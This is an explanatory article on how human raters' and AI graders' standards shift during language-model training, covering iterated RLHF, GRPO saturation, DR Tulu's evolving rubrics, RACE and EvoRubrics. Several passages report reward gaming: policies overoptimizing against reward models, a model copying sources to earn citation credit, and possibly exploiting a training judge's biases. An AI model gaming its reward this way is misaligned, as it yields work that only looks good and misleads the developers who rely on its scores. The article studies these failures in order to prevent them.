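Anthropic and Meta both had raters compare responses, so a change in standards that applied equally to both responses couldn't have made their labels contradict each other. The risk is greater with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which Lambert describes as one of the most common ways to collect user feedback. Some training methods directly use these ratings of individual responses.

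A changing standard can also affect comparisons when annotators rate how much better one answer is. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to score the preferred answer higher by a margin, which was larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". If annotators came to regard small flaws as serious, the same two answers would get a larger margin later, though this scenario is doubtful. The effect on Llama 2 was probably small, because adding margins raised the reward model's average accuracy only from 62.5% to about 63%.

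### Rating one answer in both rounds

The developer in the example can detect the shift by having the 6 from round one rated again in round two. It scored +1 then and scores 6 − 8 = −2 now, so the standard has risen by 3. Adding 3 to the other round-two ratings gives the 7 a +2 and the 9 a +4. The four answers now score −1, +1, +2 and +4, which puts them in the right order with the right gaps between them.

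With yes/no ratings, the shared answer reveals the change in standards only if its quality lies between the two, as the 6 does. With only one shared answer, we also can't tell whether all scores shifted equally or by amounts that depend on quality. If the 4's score fell by 5 points while the 6's fell by 3, the correction would have to vary with quality.

Human ratings are noisy too, so one repeat isn't enough. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. In each session, a scientist rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the scientists it would be. Between sessions, the researchers adjusted their idea-selection program to match the first ratings and used it to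 choose the second set of AI ideas.

The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the repeated idea also scored 0.44 points higher the second time. After the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the repeated idea, the second set was 0.16 points worse than the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scientists had become more lenient, if anything, but the 0.44 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The weights they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change reliably, so there was no clear sign that they had reordered their priorities. The firmest result is that a single repeated rating can vary widely. One scientist's rating of the same idea had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident of a real change. By the same calculation, it takes about 20 repeated ratings to reduce the margin of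 error to one point.

### Four rounds with a rater that never changed

When a developer pools labels from several rounds, both the model's answers and the raters' standards may have changed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran an experiment in which only the answers changed. They replaced human raters with a large reward model that judged answers the same way in every round, and used its scores, called gold scores, to measure the policy's true quality.

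The researchers were studying *overoptimization*, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so its predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the fixed rater chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model, about a hundredth the size of the rater, and trained a policy on its scores. They ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times, with a different random seed each time.

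They tried three ways of choosing the data for each new reward model:

- *Take last* uses only the newest comparisons.
- *Concatenate* uses all the comparisons collected so far.
- *Sample* draws some comparisons from every round but keeps the total constant.

All three methods did much better than a single round. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each policy's answers had moved from those of its starting point. After one round, policies collapsed to negative gold scores beyond a distance of about 200, but after four rounds, they still had positive scores at such distances. Concatenating gave the highest scores, especially at distances between 50 and 200, and sampling did slightly better than taking only the newest data. Improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

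Concatenating had an advantage, because by the fourth round it used about four times as much data. Comparing sampling with taking only the newest data is fairer, since both used the same amount. Replacing some of the newest comparisons with older ones did no harm and may have helped a little, even though the older ones were of answers from earlier policies. So a change in the answers doesn't by itself make old labels harmful. If old labels did harm a model trained on human labels, a change in the raters would be a more likely cause.

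The experiment can't show how much damage a changing rater would do, since its rater never changed. With comparisons, the main danger would be raters changing which answers they prefer. After four equal rounds, three-quarters of the combined data comes from the first three. If human raters changed their minds about some kind of answer just before the last round, their old comparisons of such answers would outnumber the new ones by three to one.

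Wolf and colleagues also kept the reward model from every round and averaged the models' scores. With small reward models, this did no better than using the newest one alone, but with larger ones it came close to matching concatenation. Averaging would also prevent the reversal in the worked example if each reward model learned its round's rule well enough to apply it to every answer. The rules q − 5 and q − 8 average to q − 6.5, which ranks all four answers correctly.

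Damage to the policy was harder to undo. Policies that restarted from the original model in each round did best. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy couldn't recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Meta had a milder problem when it trained the third version of its chat model only on answers from the second. The new version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all the earlier versions.

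### Criteria that people discover by grading

Raters may also reorder answers because they have learned something. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. In the main task, a model had listed the named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets. The developers graded its lists with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

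The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered some of them only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Another developer noticed that the model sometimes kept the hashtag symbol and sometimes dropped it, and had to rethink what to accept. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. It could happen even when the developers graded a fixed set of outputs, so it doesn't require an improving model.

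Some criteria became looser. Two developers at first rejected any list containing something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to accept a list if most of its entries were proper nouns. One of them also mentioned giving bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones, despite not thinking the output was bad. A manager who checked only for consistency would approve those grades, even though they reflected an opinion the rater no longer held.

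When a new criterion corrects an oversight, the later standard is better informed and the early labels are the ones to discard. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Suppose they had started clicking on the links in the third round and ranked these replies lower as a result. Pooling both sets of comparisons would teach the assistant that a broken link is sometimes an advantage, and adjusting the new labels to match the old standard would be even worse.

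But later standards aren't always better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) examined how people assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. During the first two, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round, they gave more credit to answers with several references, and in one set of ratings they seemed to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. A developer who automatically trusted the later labels could teach a model to write long answers that only look well researched.

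Developers therefore need to know why a standard changed. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates to raters' guidelines, which clarify the existing rules and leave old labels valid, from modifications, which contradict those rules and require the project to review or discard the affected labels. Which labels deserve more trust can also depend on the raters' role, of the three that Coyne describes.

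Some old labels can be corrected with little effort. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* separates changes that a program can apply exactly from those that need human judgment. In the tweet task, a program could recheck every old list for hashtag symbols. People would have to apply a vaguer criterion, but they could concentrate on the cases most uncertain and most representative of the rest. Shankar and colleagues likewise suggest having people reassess outputs after the criteria change, as teachers do when they revise a grading scheme partway through marking assignments.

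### Do paid raters become stricter?

No published study appears to have measured whether paid raters' standards rise while they label data for a language model. Measuring this would require the same people to rate the same answers again as the project went on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

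The records of past projects don't settle the question. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices from the first stage, 70% from the middle stage and 67% from the weekly rounds. At Meta, close calls became more common. A simpler explanation for both trends than changes in the raters is that two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, but changes in the raters could have contributed. Both companies also changed their pool of raters.

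The best direct evidence of rising standards comes from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that stayed the same. Among voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 percentage points per month. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the site ran the models didn't explain the rise.

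A "both are bad" vote can reveal a shift in the raters' standard that affects both answers equally, which a choice between the two cannot. The models on the site improved greatly over time, yet the overall share of these votes ended near where it began, as r = q − c predicts when quality and the standard rise together.

Practice at voting seems to explain only part of the change. Controlling for how many votes people had already cast reduced the monthly rise from 1.90 points to 1.50. People who started voting later also began with higher standards. They may have raised their expectations by using better models elsewhere, in which case a developer couldn't restore the old standard by hiring new raters.

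Paid raters might behave differently from Arena voters, because they follow written guidelines and developers can train them to apply a fixed standard. Arena voters write their own prompts and vote when they like.

Other recent studies measured inconsistency rather than a rising standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate you would expect if people picked their usual favorite 80% of the time in each session. The researchers found slight preferences so inconsistent that they tested models only on strong ones. Slight preferences also became more common in Llama 2's later batches.

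Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in one dataset in which the same person scored identical answers at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how much a typical score changes or whether scores tend to fall over time.

In a second dataset, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These people tended to judge content as less harmful, so their inconsistency didn't average out. The researchers interpret these inconsistencies as a sign that some labels reflect no real preference, but they leave open whether removing such labels would produce a better reward model.

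Working conditions could also change raters' preferences. People who read distressing material for weeks might come to prefer different answers, and averaging across raters wouldn't remove a change they all shared. No measurements support this hypothesis yet. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small set of items would provide some evidence of how stable raters' judgments are.

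## DR Tulu: grading criteria replaced as the model satisfies them

Developers have little control over how strict human raters become, but they can change an AI grader's instructions at any time. They have a reason to do so, because scores saturate under a fixed standard once the model being trained has learned to meet it.

### When every answer gets the same score

A common way to train language models on scores is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the program works out each answer's advantage within the group:

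advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The policy-gradient update uses the advantage as feedback. The group average is the baseline, so a shift in the grader's standard that changes every score in the group equally cancels out.

Suppose the grader checks one yes/no criterion and the model writes eight answers. If four pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If seven pass, each pass gets about +0.4 and the failure about −2.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that developers can easily miss this, because accuracy and the usual training curves look stable while the updates stop having any effect.

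If the model passes the criterion with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p). A pass is 1 − p above the average score and a failure is p below it, so the average squared distance from it is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Chance of passing | Variance | Chance that all eight answers score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

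When the model passes 99% of the time, this criterion gives GRPO no training signal in about 12 of every 13 groups. The remaining groups still produce strong updates, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. This enlargement can fail when scores are finer than yes or no. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies models that operate phone apps, points out that if scores differ only minutely, ε dominates the denominator and the advantages shrink toward zero.

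Making the grader more accurate doesn't solve the problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3, so it nearly triples if the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01. It applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because such a model can still give the answers almost equal scores. The theorem covers policy-gradient training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can offset some of the slowdown.

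To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model in place of human judgment. They made a copy that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. A language model trained on this copy improved more slowly than models trained on reward models that spread scores more widely but ranked only about 60 to 65% of its answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of training passes, one of these inaccurate reward models worked better than the original. Over longer training, an inaccurate reward model carries a greater risk of overoptimization.

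The researchers also proved that different starting policies can need different reward models. A model that has trained for weeks is in effect a different policy from the one it started as, so a reward model that separated its early answers well may separate its later ones poorly. Applying the result to a single model over time is an inference, since the researchers compared separate models and didn't follow one as it improved.

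### How DR Tulu rewrites its criteria

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research assistant, developed mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. No simple check can tell whether such an answer is good, so its developers use a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, a second language model judges whether the answer meets it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is

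score = sum of (weight × judgment) / sum of the positive weights

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and −1. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, partly meets the second and has the fault described in the third scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, argue that no fixed list can cover all the ways a long answer might be good or bad. Their method gives each training question its own list and keeps revising it:

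1. Before training, a program searches the internet for the question, and a language model turns the results into criteria. These *persistent* criteria stay in use throughout training.
2. Each time the question comes up, DR Tulu writes eight answers.
3. A language model compares the answers with one another and with the current list, and writes new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or newly found facts that the list lacks. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying search results word for word to earn credit for accurate citations.
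4. The judge scores all eight answers on the persistent criteria, any criteria kept from earlier visits and the new ones. GRPO then updates the model.
5. The program measures how much the eight scores vary on each criterion that isn't persistent. It deletes criteria on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the largest spread.

The judge applies the same list to all eight answers, and the program doesn't reuse old scores, so GRPO never compares scores given under different standards. This avoids the reversal that can occur when a developer pools human ratings from several rounds.

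The fifth step favors criteria that about half the answers meet, since those have the largest variance. This keeps the standard close to the model's current ability, much as a percentile schedule does with an animal. But variance doesn't measure importance. If four of eight answers use clear headings and seven give the right drug dose, the headings criterion has the larger variance and would outrank the dose criterion. Razin and colleagues also found that high variance isn't enough by itself. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

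The rule can also delete a criterion too early. If the model meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight answers will pass in 43% of groups, and the program will then delete the criterion. A criterion that the model meets only 10% of the time is equally likely to be deleted, because all eight answers may fail, yet it could describe the skill the model should learn next. The language model can write the criterion again later, but each question came up only about 14 times in the full training run, or about once every 275 steps.

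### How much the changing criteria added

DR Tulu first learned from examples of good research written by stronger models, which brought its average score to 53.9 on four benchmarks covering scientific literature, health and general research questions. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 65.6. The training took 70 days and 4,000 steps.

That gain of 11.7 points comes from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, including the persistent criteria and small extra rewards for searching, formatting and citing sources. To isolate the effect of the changing criteria, Shao and colleagues trained another model using only the persistent ones. Its average on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The curriculum view predicts this widening, since a fixed list should become less useful as the model improves.

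A 2-point difference is modest but probably more than noise. In another training run, the researchers split the run in two and turned off the citation reward in one branch. The branches' averages ended only 0.6 points apart, and the researchers regarded them as comparable.

The comparison still doesn't show that changing the criteria caused the improvement. The model with evolving criteria was also graded on more criteria, and the language model that wrote them could draw on facts DR Tulu had found in its searches. A fairer test would collect the criteria written during one run and use them all, unchanged, from the start of another. If the second run did equally well, the benefit would come from better criteria rather than from introducing them gradually.

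The source of the criteria mattered in another experiment, which compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 steps. One general rubric for all questions gave an average of 54.8, barely above the starting point of 54.7. Criteria that a language model wrote for each question from memory gave 55.6, and criteria based on searches gave 56.7. Searching made the criteria more concrete. Only 22% of those written from memory stated a specific fact that an answer should contain, compared with 56% of the persistent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. Evolving criteria were no more specific than persistent ones, so any advantage they had must have come from something else, such as covering new facts and faults.

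The grader doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. The main run used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 to write the evolving criteria and GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers. Shao and colleagues replaced both with Qwen3-8B, the model they built DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the OpenAI graders.

A small case study in the appendix shows how a new criterion can correct an unexpected fault. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. Both versions of the experiment began with one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey, and in one example the code loaded a file of survey responses, as if the request had been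 about a questionnaire.

In the version with evolving criteria, the language model detected the code and wrote negative criteria against it, and answers containing it became less common. The fixed criterion could not discourage them. This shows the mechanism works, but the comparison favors evolving criteria, because no developer would normally grade a survey paper on one citation.

### Ending a reward and adding a penalty

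DR Tulu's method can change the reward for an established behavior in two ways, only one of which punishes the model for what it learned earlier.

When all eight answers meet a criterion, the program deletes it. The behavior no longer earns a reward, but answers that still show it aren't penalized. The deletion doesn't immediately change the advantages GRPO computes from the rubric scores. Suppose all eight answers cite the main study and half of them also explain its limits, with equal weights for both criteria. The scores are 1 and 0.5, which give advantages of +1 and −1. Without the first criterion, the scores become 1 and 0, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Deleting the criterion shifts all the scores by the same amount and widens the gaps between them in proportion, and GRPO's formula cancels both effects.

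A negative criterion can reverse an earlier reward. DR Tulu received a small extra reward when its sources supported its claims, and the easiest way to ensure this is to copy the source. Suppose copied answers earned 1.0 and paraphrased ones 0.8, so that GRPO reinforced copying. If a new criterion then takes 0.5 off copied answers, they earn 0.5 and GRPO reinforces paraphrasing instead. This reordering means the model has to unlearn a habit that its training encouraged.

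The virtual dog's trainers made a similar reversal when they rewarded a step that replaced bad behavior and later punished the same step for replacing better behavior. The dog's step was a detour both times, whereas copying was a fault from the start that the original criteria failed to detect. The later score is therefore the better guide to what the developers wanted, as it is when a rater discovers that a chatbot's links don't work. Because of the inconsistency, some training time went to learning the habit and then removing it.

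A negative criterion works only while the answers differ on it. If all eight answers copy their sources, they all receive the same penalty, which has no effect under GRPO, and the program deletes the criterion. The instructions for writing new criteria also exclude anything that applies equally to every answer. It is therefore important to catch bad habits early, because once one has become universal, the method can't correct it unless a persistent criterion or one of the extra rewards happens to favor the rare answer without it.

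Later criteria can contradict deleted ones because the language model is given only the current list when it writes new criteria. It might reward detailed background in one visit and penalize excessive background several visits later, after the first criterion has been deleted. The penalty would be a useful correction if the answers had become too long, but if the language model had no consistent standard for length, the policy could alternate between longer and shorter answers.

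### Skills that no longer earn a reward

Deleting a satisfied criterion is harmless at first, but the model may later lose the skill. If answers stop citing the main study and no remaining criterion mentions it, nothing in the rubric will discourage the omission. Faults could also return. Once Python code has disappeared from all eight answers, for example, they all get the same score on the criterion against it, so the program removes that criterion.

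The persistent criteria protect against this for the points they cover. Such a criterion has no effect on the advantages while every answer meets it, but it affects them again as soon as one answer fails. If the eight answers were otherwise equal, the one that failed would get an advantage of about −2.6. Persistent criteria can also provide a fixed reference across stages of training. But they come from a search done before training began, so they don't protect anything that only the evolving criteria rewarded.

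The citation reward is the closest thing to a test of whether skills decay. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving performance and was slowing training. In the split run, which they followed to step 1,300, turning it off did no harm on average. But in the main run, citation performance eventually dropped, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. The skill seems to have lasted for hundreds of steps without the reward, then weakened sometime in the next two thousand.

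This is only indirect evidence about rubric criteria, because the researchers turned off the citation reward for every question at once. When the program deletes a criterion for one question, the lists for similar questions may still contain something like it. The example does show that a reward can still help a model keep a skill after it is no longer needed to improve that skill. With little extra computation, developers could test for this by occasionally scoring new answers on a sample of deleted criteria and restoring any that the model has begun to fail.

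### A reward that fell while the model improved

A model's scores may fall even as its work improves if the criteria also become harder. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed this in models trained on math problems. Each model solved problems and wrote criteria for judging its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, unchanging model checked whether the reasoning met them.

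A criterion was valid only if some attempts at the problem met it and others didn't, and if meeting it had a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model earned one reward for solving the problem, another for reasoning that met the valid criteria, and a third for the share of its proposed criteria that were valid. The third reward encouraged it to replace criteria that every attempt already met.

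During training, the reward for good reasoning fell while accuracy rose. In a second version without the reward for writing valid criteria, the reasoning reward rose as the model learned to satisfy its own criteria, but accuracy ended lower. The first version's criteria also became more closely related to correct answers, while in the second version this relationship stayed about the same.

A developer who watched only the reasoning reward would have chosen the worse model. Sheng and colleagues could tell whether a lower reward reflected a higher standard or worse work because math problems have known answers. These answers also kept the standard from rising in pointless ways, because a criterion that was merely hard to meet wouldn't correlate with correctness.

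The gains were fairly small. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of problems, compared with 34.8% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On the 2025 competition, the figures were 33.3% and 32.5%. The method also stops working when every attempt at a problem is correct, because no criterion can then correlate with correctness, which it must do to qualify.

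Shao and colleagues had no answer key for long reports when they trained DR Tulu. A model that skipped the initial training on examples earned a higher training reward than the one that had it, but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suspect that it may have learned to score well with the particular judge used in training. Within a single run, however, higher rewards usually came with better benchmark scores.

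### Changing the criteria only when scores saturate

DR Tulu revises a question's criteria each time the question comes up in training, whether or not the old criteria still distinguish between the answers. Other methods follow a fixed schedule. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, EvoLM, in which the same model spends 50 steps learning to answer and then 50 steps learning to write criteria.

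The timetable didn't prevent saturation. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups in which every answer got the same score stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed RACE, which changes what the model practices when it detects signs of saturation. After each step, RACE measures the share of groups whose scores are both high and nearly equal. When a running average of that share passes a threshold, initially 40%, the model switches from practicing answers to practicing writing criteria. It switches back when its criteria stop improving.

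RACE also distinguishes two reasons for equal scores. If the answers are nearly the same in wording and meaning, better criteria can't help much, so RACE leaves those answers out of training. If the answers differ, the criteria are probably at fault, and RACE saves the answers as material for writing better criteria. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's criteria listed general steps, such as relating length to width and choosing a way to find the maximum, and required the correct area without stating it. RACE's criteria gave the area as 144 and required an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square.

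Under RACE, 24.5% of groups still had identical scores, but the share didn't rise over time. In 95.5% of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so scores almost always became uninformative because the model had met the standard, not because the standard was too hard. The answer-practice phases also shortened, from an average of 27 steps in the first half of training to 21 in the second, as the improving model reached saturation sooner.

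RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed criteria written by GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues gave RACE a fixed timetable but kept its way of sorting groups, its average fell to 71.3, which suggests the timing matters. But aiming for shorter phases or leaving out fewer groups also reduced the average, to 71.4 in each case, so nearly all of the advantage over EvoLM depends on these settings. The benchmarks test math, code, reasoning and knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about long reports of the kind DR Tulu writes.

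Unlike DR Tulu, RACE has a safeguard against new criteria reordering the answers. From each saved group, it takes the answers that scored highest and lowest under the old criteria. New criteria earn a reward for widening the gap between these two answers and a penalty for reversing their order. This is meant to preserve the old ranking, which protects the model from contradictory training signals but can also preserve a mistake. If the old criteria ranked a copied answer above an honest paraphrase, RACE would reward new criteria for ranking it further above. If the two answers tied under the old criteria, an arbitrary rule decides which one counts as better, although only about 5% of the cases the researchers examined were close to a tie.

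## EvoRubrics: a grader trained alongside the model it grades

DR Tulu's criteria changed throughout training, but the language model that wrote them stayed the same. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) also train the rubric writer, updating it at every step alongside the model it grades. They tested this method with and without human-approved criteria, and the tests without them show what happens when nothing outside training keeps the standard constant.

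### One model in two roles

Both roles share a base model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Training leaves the base model's own weights alone and adjusts two small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. With one adapter switched on, the model answers questions. With the other, it writes rubrics. The training questions come from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which experts wrote grading criteria. Each question goes through four steps:

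1. The model writes four answers.
2. It switches adapters and writes four rubrics. Each has 9 to 11 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points.
3. A separate judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer on every rubric, which gives 16 scores.
4. GRPO updates both adapters. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

EvoRubrics, like DR Tulu, grades all the answers in a group with the same rubrics and stores no scores. But unlike the model that writes DR Tulu's criteria, its rubric writer doesn't have access to the answers, so it has to learn from its own rewards which kinds of criteria currently distinguish them.

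Those rewards have four parts, with equal weight:

- *Separation*: the rubric gives the four answers different scores.
- *Variety*: its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- *Agreement*: the judge considers it similar to the experts' rubric for that question.
- *Usefulness*: when the model revises its answers with the rubric in hand, their scores on the experts' rubric go up.

The separation reward is the standard deviation of the scores:

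separation = √[ (1/M) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

Here M is the number of answers, Sᵢ is the rubric's score for answer i, and S̄ is the average of those scores. Suppose a question has four answers, with A the worst and D the best:

| Rubric | A | B | C | D | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ranks the answers correctly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Ranks them backwards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

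In the correct ranking, the average is 0.5 and the scores lie 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 away from it. The squared distances average 0.05, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22. The backwards ranking earns the same reward. Separation therefore encourages the writer to find new distinctions between answers, but only the agreement and usefulness rewards encourage it to favor the better answers, because both depend on the experts' rubrics.

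The rubric writer sometimes penalizes what it should reward. Ding and colleagues print a rubric for a question about the warning signs of severe throat swelling. It takes off 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing noise, and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. But it adds 8 points for specific examples of emergency warning signs. Averaging over four rubrics dilutes such mistakes, unless several rubrics share them.

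### Results with the experts' rubrics as an anchor

Ding and colleagues first trained each model to imitate answers from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Every reinforcement-learning method in their comparison started from that point. They then tested the models on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases, and reported the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. They used the same measure on RaR-Medicine, a second medical test, whose criteria come from language models. FollowBench tests general instruction-following, and its figure is the percentage of instructions for which an answer met every constraint. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

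| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 |
| After imitation | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 |
| Co-trained writer, no expert rubrics | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 |
| Co-trained writer, anchored to expert rubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 |

The anchored version did best on all three tests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 42.27 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 38.33 for fixed rubrics and 25.92 for the base model. Its 3.9-point lead over fixed rubrics was less than half its lead with the smaller model. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, its first-round score was 7.48 out of 10, below the base model's 8.04.

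Ding and colleagues also tested a frozen rubric writer, which still produced rubrics for each question but never learned from the results. This version did better than fixed expert rubrics and worse than full co-training. It appears to have scored 29.14 on HealthBench Hard, 51.39 on RaR-Medicine and 49.88 on FollowBench. On HealthBench Hard, most of co-training's advantage over expert rubrics therefore came from training the writer, while on FollowBench most of it was present without that training. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from rubrics written by a model like itself. Averaging four rubrics may also have helped, since the fixed-rubric version used only one per question.

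A serious weakness of these comparisons is that Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. Some results suggest that single runs can be misleading. One rival method, which collects new criteria from an outside language model during training, cut the smaller model's HealthBench Hard score from 23.75 to 8.04 but raised the larger model's from 34.27 to 37.74. Without repeated runs, it's impossible to tell whether the smaller model's drop was typical.

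The other weakness is that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers in both training and testing. A model that learned to exploit this judge's biases would score higher without giving better medical advice. The fixed-rubric model trained with the same judge, so it has the same problem. But co-training used 16 of the judge's scores per question instead of 4, which may have given the model more chances to learn those biases.

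### Removing the experts' rubrics

The version without expert rubrics tests the inconsistency view most directly. It keeps the separation and variety rewards and drops the agreement reward. It still rewards rubrics that help the model revise its answers, but measures the improvement with the writer's own rubric. None of these rewards uses a standard outside the two roles and the judge. Ding and colleagues tried this version only with the smaller model.

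On HealthBench Hard, this version scored 34.00, close to the anchored version's 36.64. The test uses the experts' criteria, which this version never saw in training. The model therefore learned something experts value from a changing standard with no anchor. This counts against the claim that a changing standard is too inconsistent for a model to learn from.

Results on the other two tests support the inconsistency view. On RaR-Medicine, the unanchored version scored 41.70, far below the anchored version's 60.50 and the base model's 56.04. On FollowBench, it scored 34.47, compared with 53.92 for the anchored version and 47.76 for the base model.

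However, the comparison with the base model exaggerates the harm. Imitation had already lowered the model's scores by about 10 points on RaR-Medicine and 9 on FollowBench. From there, unanchored co-training lowered them by another 4.0 and 4.3 points, while fixed expert rubrics did about as much damage, lowering them by 3.5 and 6.3. Both versions may have learned habits that earn points on HealthBench but don't help elsewhere.

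The frozen writer is a better comparison because it differs from the unanchored one mainly in not being trained. In the scores above, training the writer without an anchor raised the model's HealthBench Hard score by about 5 points but lowered its RaR-Medicine score by about 10 and its FollowBench score by about 15. Training it with an anchor raised all three. This suggests that a moving standard isn't harmful in itself but needs something to keep it moving in a useful direction. When Ding and colleagues removed only one of the writer's four rewards, the model still scored at least 46 on RaR-Medicine and 45 on FollowBench, so either link to the experts' rubrics may be enough to prevent the worst losses.

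The unanchored rewards would let the standard drift in an unhelpful direction. A writer can earn the revision reward by asking for something easy to add, such as a stock warning, whether or not it improves the answer. The same criterion also earns a separation reward if some answers already contain the warning and others don't.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the writer drifted toward safety, which their medical training data emphasizes. When they used its rubrics to choose between pairs of answers to safety questions, the choices matched people's 53.75% of the time, compared with 28.80% for the base model's rubrics. But the figure was already 57.50% after imitation, so co-training probably didn't cause the change. Across all subjects, agreement was 50.96% without the anchor and 51.90% with it, when guessing would give about 50%, so rubrics that improved the model's answers were of little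 use for predicting human preferences.

### A fixed core with changing additions

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a similarly named method released a month earlier, keeps part of its standard fixed. Before training, the starting model writes two to eight base criteria for each question, and these never change. During training, the model writes further criteria after reading eight of its own answers, and the program saves up to ten of these per question. An answer's reward combines its scores on the base criteria and the changing ones.

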